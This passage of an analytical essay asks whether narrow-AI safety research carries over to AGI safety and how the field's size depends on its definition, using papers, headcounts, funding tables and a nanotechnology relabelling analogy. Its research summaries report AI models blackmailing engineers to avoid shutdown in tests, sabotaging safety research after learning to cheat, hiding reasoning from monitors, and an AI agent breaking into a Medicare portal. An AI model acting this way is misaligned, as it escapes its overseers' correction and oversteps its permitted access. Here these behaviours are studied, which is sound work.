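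This is about the best example we have of safety work on narrow systems carrying over to general-purpose ones. However, Christiano was already interested in advanced AI and used simple systems as a test bed. His career is good evidence that work on narrow systems can transfer when people design it to. It is weaker evidence about engineers who only want to make a car safer, and who may never publish anything a chatbot developer could use.

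A shortage of trained people may also become less of a constraint. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to fix ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. If these results hold up, a funder who pays for work on present systems to train future AGI safety researchers should look for skills beyond fixing failures that already have good tests.

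Institutions have carried over between industries before. For example, engineers adapted the general standard IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think AI safety naturally extends this tradition. They mapped which terms occur together in the 383 papers they reviewed and found four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. They match these to older concerns, such as protecting passengers in aviation and keeping complex machinery stable. The map shows that the subjects resemble each other, but not whether an aviation rule would work on a language model.

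Incident-reporting rules for narrow systems could be extended to AI agents, but they would need changes. Since 2021 the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A similar duty for AI agents would help whether or not anyone had found a technical fix. But crashes are hard to miss, whereas OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident does little good if the company doesn't notice it. Regulators would also have to require companies to look for incidents, and define incidents to include breaches in which nobody gets hurt.

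### Safety scores that rise with capability

A team might improve a safety score on today's models and still contribute nothing to AGI safety if the score would have risen anyway as models became more capable. To test for this, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to combine the results into one capability score per model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

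They then compared each model's capability rank with its rank on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. The ability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. In the table, higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

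| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
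| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | Resists the attack described above | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, so capability gains could be passed off as safety progress, or "safetywashed". TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of about 0.70 with capability even among base models, which haven't yet had safety training. That correlation therefore can't have arisen because the makers of the most capable models also spent the most on safety training.

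The patterns were similar for image and language models. Among image classifiers, resistance to projected gradient descent attacks had a correlation of −0.42 with accuracy, so neither kind of model became more robust to these attacks just by becoming more capable. One common measure of calibration (how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy) almost duplicated accuracy in both kinds of model, while another measure did not. Someone who had found that flaw while studying image classifiers could have warned language-model researchers about it.

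Ren and colleagues sensibly advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow, but a correlation among models from 2024 isn't enough to identify those problems. Some older robustness tests may have measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but not in later ones. A safety property that has always improved with capability could also stop improving in systems that can deceive their testers.

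Later work followed some of this advice. In 2025 Richard Ren and colleagues published MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study had to improve safety scores while largely preserving general ability, so they couldn't succeed just by making a model more capable. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't trained against, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is direct evidence that the methods transfer to larger models, though only for failures that people already knew how to measure.

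### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Safety training is of little use for AGI if its effects don't extend beyond the situations in the training data. The best-known experiment on how trained behaviour spreads trained a model to behave badly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

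Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code can't have been the whole cause. The misalignment seems to depend on what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

Follow-up studies found the same effect with other training data and much smaller models. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Researchers at OpenAI traced the effect partly to an internal feature associated with toxic characters, and found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a more natural version of the effect, in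 which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research. It did so in 12% of trials on one test. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations but not when it acted as an agent.

"Narrow" here describes the training examples, whereas in "narrow AI" it describes the system. Betley and colleagues used a narrow set of examples to train a general-purpose model that had already learned about villains, politics and medicine. Lane-keeping software has no such knowledge for bad training to affect. These experiments show how training in one situation affects a language model's behaviour in another, but they don't test transfer from narrow AI to AGI.

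### When good behaviour spreads

Good behaviour can spread too, depending on the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case where it didn't. Anthropic had trained its Claude 4 models to be harmless almost entirely through conversations. This had been enough for chatbots, but in fictional tests where the models could act as agents, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

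To reduce the misbehaviour, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the tests. They generated scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do so. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included good ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on cases like the tests did not improve the results of separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without making the model much safer.

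Training on very different material worked better. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on it matched the 1% result with about 1/28 as much data, and the model also did better on an audit. The quality of the reasoning again mattered. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

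In these results, as in the security-class experiment, the reasons behind an action affected how far the lesson spread. However, Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

Other researchers at the same company are less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* describes the methods that worked best after many attempts. But if safety training often fails to carry over between situations within a single model, we shouldn't assume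 it will carry over to a much more capable one.

### Shared causes and their limits

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI's social and catastrophic harms are continuous with each other. In their example, a model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions both come from its training text. They add that some catastrophes would be scaled-up versions of familiar harms, such as when damage to democratic processes becomes permanent political disempowerment.

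The example is a good one in some respects. Developers can remove both kinds of text from the training data and train a model to refuse both kinds of request, and one successful attack may defeat both refusals. But problems with the same cause may need different remedies. A filter for slurs, for instance, won't find a chemistry textbook. The problems can also develop differently as models improve. In Ren and colleagues' data, three common measures of bias, a close relative of hate speech, had little relation to capability, while hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking increased steeply with it.

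Training text may also explain some failures that seem specific to advanced AI. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's blackmail came largely from stories about badly behaved AIs, which the model fell back on where its safety training had gaps. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation takes Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument further than their own example does.

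Other failures require capability. A model can't hide its reasoning from a monitor unless it can solve the problem without writing the reasoning down, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. A weak model can't adjust its behaviour to a test it doesn't recognise. Christiano's main worry is that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Removing hateful or dangerous text from the training data wouldn't fix this, because the rewards cause it.

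The assumption that lessons from present systems will carry over to future ones has failed before. In 2019, when leading systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn human values. Language models then learned a good deal about human values from text, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts. Safety researchers who assumed future systems would resemble AlphaGo Zero would have spent much of their effort on a problem that later became easier.

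Present-day systems are more likely to resemble AGI if AI improves in small steps. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, writes in a passage quoted by Transformer that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. On this view, work on each model helps prepare for the next, so lessons never have to transfer directly from a chatbot to a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time for this. The Anthropic researcher evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

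Learning from mistakes also depends on noticing them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. A model that hid its misbehaviour during tests would look better than it was, and its developers might not find out until after release.

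## How big is AI safety under each definition?

People who expect narrow-AI safety research to carry over well to AGI can count work on fairness or image classifiers as part of the effort to make AGI safe, while those who expect little to carry over will leave that work out and see a much smaller field. Claims that AI safety is tiny or neglected therefore depend on which research the speaker includes, whether they measure the field in papers, people or money.

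### Papers

The broadest count of papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research. ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. This covers robustness, alignment, monitoring, bias, explainability (showing why a system gave a certain answer) and ways to build a specific conception of fairness into a system. If developers haven't stated their intentions, ETO assumes they don't want anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. ETO would therefore count research on stopping a credit-scoring program from illegally discriminating by race as safety research.

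ETO's definition also usually excludes research agendas, so it would probably exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which is largely one. It excludes research on indirect effects, such as AI eventually destabilising some kinds of government. Most policy research is unlikely to qualify either.

ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then made simple rules for guessing which articles were about safety, using keywords and clues such as the year of publication, and kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%. ETO used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the results, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

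ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of English-language AI research. That implies about two million AI articles, so safety's share would be nearly 3%.

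This doesn't show that safety grew faster than the rest of AI, because the two editions aren't really comparable. ETO revised its data on authors' affiliations between them. The older data contained about 13,500 articles with American authors (30% of 45,000), so the American count fell between editions even though American output rose by 66% from 2019 to 2024.

False positives are probably the main source of error, and ETO acknowledges that the classifier produces some. Even a low error rate matters because about 97% of the articles are about something else. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of those 1.94 million articles, about 19,000 of the 56,000 flagged articles would be mistakes.

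ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* used this broad definition and found 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with notable clusters on algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning. A definition limited to superintelligence would exclude most of those clusters and give a much smaller count. Semafor covered the ETO count in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

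A 2026 count of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, used a narrower definition of safety that covered frontier systems and misalignment. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by title and abstract into four classes: safety; ethics and fairness; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; and general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2%.

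| Year | Safety's share | Number of safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The rise is steep, although some of it may be relabelling. Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286). There are 34 papers on scheming and deception, and only 9 on control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The count includes interpretability but excludes explainability, although both are attempts to show how a system reaches its outputs, so the total depends a great deal on the boundary between them.

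The conference count includes 585 safety papers from 2019 to 2024, while ETO found nearly a hundred times as many. But those 585 were 1.9% of the papers accepted in those years, not far below ETO's share. Most of the gap arises because ETO searched about two million articles, while the conferences accepted about 32,000. The conference count also leaves out the large part of the field that appears only in preprints, workshops and blog posts.

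### People

The field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, according to an estimate from 2025. About 600 did technical work and 500 worked on governance, policy, advocacy and similar areas. The compiler searched, partly with an AI research tool, for organisations making a significant contribution to AGI safety, and estimated each one's size from its website. The lists contain 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations.

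Readers disagreed about whom to include. The compiler counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to governing transformative AI. That would be about six people. The employee expected similar overcounting at other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The technical list also contains mistakes, such as including Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

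An academic working on technical safety thought the undercounting was worse, because the figure covers only people at AI safety organisations and many others do the same work without using the label. The conference papers support this, since only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full text had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The search missed some links, but a headcount based on safety organisations could still leave out most of the people who write safety papers.

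The number of safety staff at AI companies also depends on the definition. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The 2025 headcount has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and their total of 85 is well below the capacity of such a flight. A broad definition would add the employees who test products for bias or deal with abusive content, and the total might then exceed that capacity.

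### Money up to 2024

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) counted only organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. It left out mainstream research, such as work on verification, even where this might be useful. Total funding was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017.

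These figures are meant to count money when researchers spend it. For instance, the estimate assumes that all the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grantees spent nothing in the year of their awards, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. It therefore appears to include Ermon's project, which wasn't about superintelligence. The figures for companies are the least reliable, because they combine conversations about how researchers spent their time with a rough cost of $300,000 per researcher. A researcher who left a lightly funded charity for OpenAI could therefore raise the total without doing any more work.

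McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025, first defines AI safety broadly as preventing negative outcomes from AI systems. But when counting funding, it restricts the term to research on risks from advanced AI, and excludes fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation and effects on jobs. McAleese quotes a total of about $9 million for 2017, and adds up grants for 2024 to get $111.2 million.

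A reader's table for the same year comes to $189 million. It includes $30 million for safety teams inside AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce, neither of which is in McAleese's table. It also lists $30 million for the Future of Life Institute, compared with McAleese's $5 million. The company figure is an estimate from the overview, which multiplied the size of each safety team by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover other costs, giving $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

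The contribution of universities is even harder to estimate. McAleese's estimates range from $220,000 a year, counting only academics connected with effective altruism, to $64 million, counting other academics too. McAleese settled on about $1 million, plus a $10 million programme at the US National Science Foundation.

The largest entry in McAleese's total, $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, is also doubtful. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million. Using that figure would raise McAleese's total to about $216 million. Part of the difference may be due to definition, because Coefficient Giving includes security and "fieldbuilding", such as training new researchers. Grants missing from the public database could explain some of the rest.

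### Money in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a platform for funding projects. The entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The bulletin doesn't define AI safety, but Manifund tries to leave out what each funder spends on other causes. The table gives the largest entries from the 1 November 2026 version.

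| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | The funder's own plans |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | The compiler's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The funder's stated maximum for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | A job advertisement |
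| Eight others | About $67m | About $202m | Mostly estimates and projections |

Coefficient Giving's own account supports the $1 billion figure, saying it is on track to commit more than that in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and that it committed $352 million in August alone. The 2025 entry is less certain. Manifund got $409 million by adding up the public grants of two funds, one for AI and one for opportunities in global catastrophic risk, but Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million. The two totals may cover different work, since the description of the smaller one doesn't mention AI policy. The 2026 amount is also easy to confuse with the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives as the organization's total for all causes in 2025.

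A commitment can cover several years of spending. The 2026 total includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have also recommended $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. In 2017, AI Impacts would have spread the Epoch grant evenly, at about $23 million a year, so its totals aren't directly comparable with the bulletin's.

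The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* said in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. By November the foundation hadn't published a list of these grants. If a quarter of the $250 million went to model safety, that would be about $63 million. Someone concerned with extinction might add the pandemic work, and someone using a broad definition could include all four areas.

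The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has lowered its 2026 estimate for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, from about $350 million to $200 million. The earlier version doubled the increase in Longview's running total over the first half of the year, from $89 million to $266 million. The later version uses the $200 million target instead.

The same money can also be counted twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes grants of its own, and another fund gives some of its money through Manifund. Manifund thinks this overlap makes little difference to the overall picture, which seems right for the smaller funds. BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons, the Transformative AI Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund together expect to give about $108 million in 2026. Even if all of it came from other funders in the table, removing the double counting would lower the total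 by only 6%. The estimates for OpenAI's foundation and Longview could be wrong by more than that.

The bulletin's omissions may matter more. It covers grant-makers, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most government spending. Its table also omits Nvidia's pledge of computing power, valued at $250 million over five years.

### One year under two definitions

We can use 2025 to see how much the definition affects comparisons with spending on AI capabilities. For a narrow definition, we can use the bulletin's $566 million, most of which comes from funders concerned about catastrophe. For a broad one, we can only guess. ETO's 56,000 articles over six years average about 9,300 a year. If each cost $100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would add about $930 million and bring the total to roughly $1.5 billion. This total counts some work twice,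 because the bulletin's funders paid for some of the articles. It also leaves out engineering that never leads to an article, such as a car maker's own testing.

Spending on capabilities can also be measured in several ways. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. At the other extreme, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* gives a forecast of more than $600 billion in capital spending by five large technology companies in 2026, 36% more than in 2025, with about 75% of it going to AI. This implies about $440 billion in 2025, including about $330 billion for AI if the share was the same that year.

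| Definition of AI safety | Dollars of Anthropic's training per safety dollar | Dollars of AI infrastructure per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ($566m) | 7 | 580 |
| Broad (about $1.5bn) | 3 | 220 |

Broadening the definition cuts either ratio by a factor of about 2.6. Using five companies' infrastructure spending instead of one company's training costs raises the ratio by a factor of 80. An advocate can therefore make the field look underfunded by comparing the narrow total with infrastructure spending, and a company can make it look well funded by comparing the broad total with one developer's training costs.

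Neither measure is good. Anthropic is only one developer, and it had other research costs. Companies also use data centres to answer customers' questions and run safety experiments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

Even with a perfect ratio, we wouldn't know whether safety gets enough money. The economist Charles Jones told his university's business school, Stanford GSB (2026), that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His estimate comes from a model of how much is worth spending to avert existential risks, so someone who thinks those risks are negligible could accept every figure above and still reject his conclusion.

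### What to ask about a funding figure

A figure for "AI safety funding" means little without answers to some further questions:

- Which harms does it cover? A grant to study chatbots' effects on teenagers could count under a broad definition, but McAleese's probably excludes it.
- Whose money is it? Totals for philanthropy say little about companies, universities or governments, and a researcher who moves from a charity to a company can disappear from the count.
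- Has the funder paid it? By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reports cited by Manifund. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, which doesn't seem to have materialised.
- Which year does it belong to? A three-year grant can make one year look generous and the next two look lean.
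- Could the same dollar appear twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one gives it to a researcher?
- How much of it is guesswork? Manifund also runs a database of grants called Trace, where AI assigns most of the cause labels and some totals are "best guesses". For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants make up only 9% of the recorded total.
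- If someone calls the amount small, what are they comparing it with?

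## Does a broad name bring AGI safety more money or less?

In the 2017 argument over the superset definition, the reader who wanted separate names feared that computer science departments might relabel ordinary research as AI safety to get grants once governments began to fund the field. The reader compared this to the 2000s, when "all chemistry got rebranded nanotech".

Sharkey replied that AI safety was not attractive enough for relabelling to matter much. Sharkey was more worried that AGI safety would get too little money, and thought that making it a separate field would increase this risk because many people disliked such work. Sharkey thought money was more likely to spill over from narrow-AI safety to AGI safety if they shared a name. For example, a ministry that would never pay for research on superintelligence might start an AI safety programme with self-driving cars in mind and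 end up funding someone like Fallenstein.

Neither of them gave figures. A broad name could also draw money away from AGI safety, if a donor worried about superintelligence gave to "AI safety" and the donation went to work on self-driving car safety.

### Is the label worth borrowing?

Sharkey's first reply was reasonable in 2017, when the field had roughly $10 million a year. Manifund expects about $1.85 billion in 2026, so a department that ignored the label in 2017 now has good reason to reconsider it. Researchers therefore have a motive to relabel their work, but that isn't evidence that they have done so. The rise in safety papers at leading conferences doesn't show it either, because researchers may have changed their work or only their description of it.

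Researchers also gain less from relabelling their work as safety when they can get funding without doing so. GovCIO Media's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come* reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) spent over $800 million on AI in the 2023 fiscal year. Its programme for safe AI had $10 million a year, or about 1% of that, so most American AI researchers had little need to mention safety.

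The effect of a broad name also depends on the funder's expertise. Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026 comes from grant-makers who worry about catastrophe and employ specialists. They can ask how a project would help control a very capable system, and turn it down if the answer is vague. A government agency with a broad remit may find this harder.

### How nanotechnology became a funding category

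An umbrella term is a broad label that groups varied research under one promise to society, which helps to raise money for it. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) describes how such terms form. Scientists adjust their proposals, especially the wording, to fit what governments care about. Officials need to spend research budgets on something they can defend as useful. A term catches on when it suits both groups. Universities then set up centres and courses under the new name, and people start to argue about which research is central to the field and which falls outside it.

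Nanotechnology is one of their two main cases. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of ten hydrogen atoms. The engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nano-technology" in 1974, but Eric Drexler made it famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined machines that would build things by putting atoms or molecules in place one at a time, an idea called molecular manufacturing. Some of these machines, called assemblers, would build other machines. Drexler's Foresight Institute, also founded in 1986, held conferences and attracted followers.

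Most scientists who worked at the nanometre scale saw no need for the word "nanotechnology" and were content to call their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry. The scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, won its inventors a Nobel Prize in 1986, but neither the press release nor their lecture mentioned nanotechnology. People later cited that prize as a landmark in the field's history.

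The change came from Washington, where Mihail Roco, who advised NSF on nanotechnology, brought together officials from several agencies in 1997. A working group met through 1998 and drew up a plan. In June 1999 the chemist Richard Smalley told a House committee that a "golden new era" was about to begin. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in early 2000, and its backers promised a third industrial revolution. Rip and Voß call the announcement a "clinching event", the moment when what scientists offered and what officials wanted came together under one name.

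Other governments compared their nanotechnology spending with America's and argued that they mustn't fall behind. Scientists put the word "nanotechnology" in their grant proposals, and research centres added it to their names, as some had already begun to do. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

In Slate's *Why I'm Suffering From Nanotechnology Fatigue*, a scientist who had studied nanoparticles since 1989 recalls a colleague calling the word "nanotechnology" "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". Chemists, physicists and even some biologists began publicly calling themselves nanotechnologists almost overnight. Years later, some still admitted in private that the word was a convenient label for what they had always done.

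### What happened to molecular manufacturing

Drexler objected to the relabelling. According to *"NANO" A GIGANTIC LABEL*, an article on Military.com, he complained that "nanotechnology" had become "little more than a marketing term" for work that scientists had been doing for decades. Congress had recently earmarked $2.4 billion for the national initiative, and little if any of it was going to the kind of project he had in mind. Drexler had an obvious interest in saying so, but Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to nanotechnology, agreed that scientists were using the name to dress up chemistry, biology and materials science.

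Drexler lost a share of the money and, in Rip and Voß's judgment, the struggle over the name. Once the word "nanotechnology" was valuable, the scientists using it had to decide who else could use it, and they commonly dismissed molecular manufacturing as science fiction. Smalley, who acknowledged that Drexler's vision and meetings had inspired him, became a leading critic, and the two debated in 2003 whether molecular manufacturing was possible. Drexler tried to claim that his was the "deep" nanotechnology and the rest was superficial.

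Tahan (2006), in *Identifying Nanotechnology in Society*, concedes that in many respects nanotechnology was a "cover justification" for spending more on the physical sciences. But in defense of the broad label, he argues that knowledge of how complicated small systems behave might one day help people build things atom by atom, so research that had nothing to do with Drexler's machines could still contribute to them. This resembles the argument that work on present AI systems will help with AGI.

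Tahan also shows how a loose definition lets people count old work as new. In 2004 Craig Barrett, then head of the chip-maker Intel, observed that the formal definition of nanotechnology covered anything smaller than 100 nanometres. Every transistor Intel made was smaller than that, so Barrett said all of the company's investment was investment in nanotechnology. Tahan objects that Intel was only shrinking a familiar device. It wasn't using any physical effect special to that scale, and such effects were causing it trouble. If a government defined AI safety as anything that makes an AI system more reliable, a software company could similarly claim that most of its engineers work on AI safety.

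The new name eventually changed the research too. For the first few years scientists could largely pursue their own interests, but by the late 2000s politicians wanted practical results. A Dutch programme that ran from 2003 to 2010 described its projects as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to present much of its work as research on energy, water, health and food, and came under pressure to spend 15% of its budget on nanotechnology's risks.

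The Slate article credits the broad label with important discoveries and with making it easier for scientists from different disciplines to work together. But someone who supported the label in 2000 to get money for molecular manufacturing would have been badly disappointed.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

We don't know whether Drexler would have raised more money under a separate name. Many scientists thought his machines couldn't work, and the government might never have opened an office for molecular manufacturing. The nanotechnology case is therefore good evidence that scientists relabel their work when the money is large, and that newcomers can push out the people who popularised a term. It is much weaker evidence that the broad label reduced those people's funding.

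AGI safety is also in a stronger position than molecular manufacturing was. It has wealthy funders who can pay for it however governments define "AI safety", and it has more support among scientists. In May 2023, leading AI researchers and the heads of AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so mainstream AI researchers would find it hard to dismiss AGI safety the way Drexler's critics dismissed molecular manufacturing.

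The technologies also differ. In 2006 Tahan could mockingly ask where the nanomachines were, but AI agents that get around their developers' barriers, as one did in the Medicare breach, already exist. Researchers who only want to make today's agents reliable are working on systems that AGI safety researchers also want to study, whereas a chemist improving a coating was working on something very different from a molecular assembler.

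Finally, nanotechnology's promoters promised new wealth. NSF once forecast a $1 trillion market by 2015. People who work on AI safety mostly promise that something bad won't happen, which is harder to sell. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that safety gets less priority in industry because companies find it hard to make money from it. Companies should therefore be less tempted to relabel their work as safety, but this wouldn't deter a university department that depends on grants.

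### A break-even calculation

We can make the disagreement between Sharkey and the reader more precise with some simple algebra. Suppose that fundraisers must choose between two labels. Under a broad label they would raise *B*, and a share *s* of that would go to AGI safety. Each dollar of the remainder would be worth *t* dollars to AGI safety. If *t* is 0, the other work doesn't help with AGI at all, and if *t* is 1, it helps as much as work aimed at AGI. Under a separate label they would raise *N*, all of it for AGI safety. The broad label is better for AGI safety if

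*B*(*s* + *t*(1 − *s*)) > *N*.

If *B* is $100 million, *N* is $10 million and *s* is 5%, then under the broad label AGI safety gets $5 million directly and other work gets $95 million. For the broad label to beat the separate one, that $95 million has to be worth more than another $5 million to AGI safety, or about 5 cents per dollar. In general, the break-even value of *t* is (*N*/*B* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

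| Raised under broad label (*B*) | Raised under separate label (*N*) | Share for AGI safety (*s*) | Broad label wins if *t* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $10m | 5% | 5% |
| $100m | $10m | 0% | 10% |
| $100m | $10m | 10% | 0% |
| $30m | $10m | 5% | 30% |
| $100m | $50m | 5% | 47% |

All of these numbers are invented, but they show what would have to be true for each side to be right. Sharkey's argument is strongest if *B* is many times larger than *N*, which was plausible when few funders would support AGI safety. The reader feared that relabelling would push *s* towards zero, as it did for molecular manufacturing, and suspected that *t* was low. The evidence on whether safety work transfers to more capable systems suggests that *t* varies widely between projects, so a single value for a whole programme can only be an average.

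The case for the broad label has become harder to make as *N* has grown. Most of the $566 million that Manifund recorded for 2025 came from funders concerned about catastrophe. If they would have given the same amount under the name "AGI safety", and *s* and *t* were both 5%, a broad label would have to raise about $5.8 billion a year to bring AGI safety as much money.

The value of *t* can also be negative. Some work that people call safety research mainly makes systems more capable, and someone who thinks AGI is coming too soon may consider it harmful. If *t* were −10% in the first row of the table, the $95 million would cancel out the $5 million and do a further $4.5 million worth of damage.

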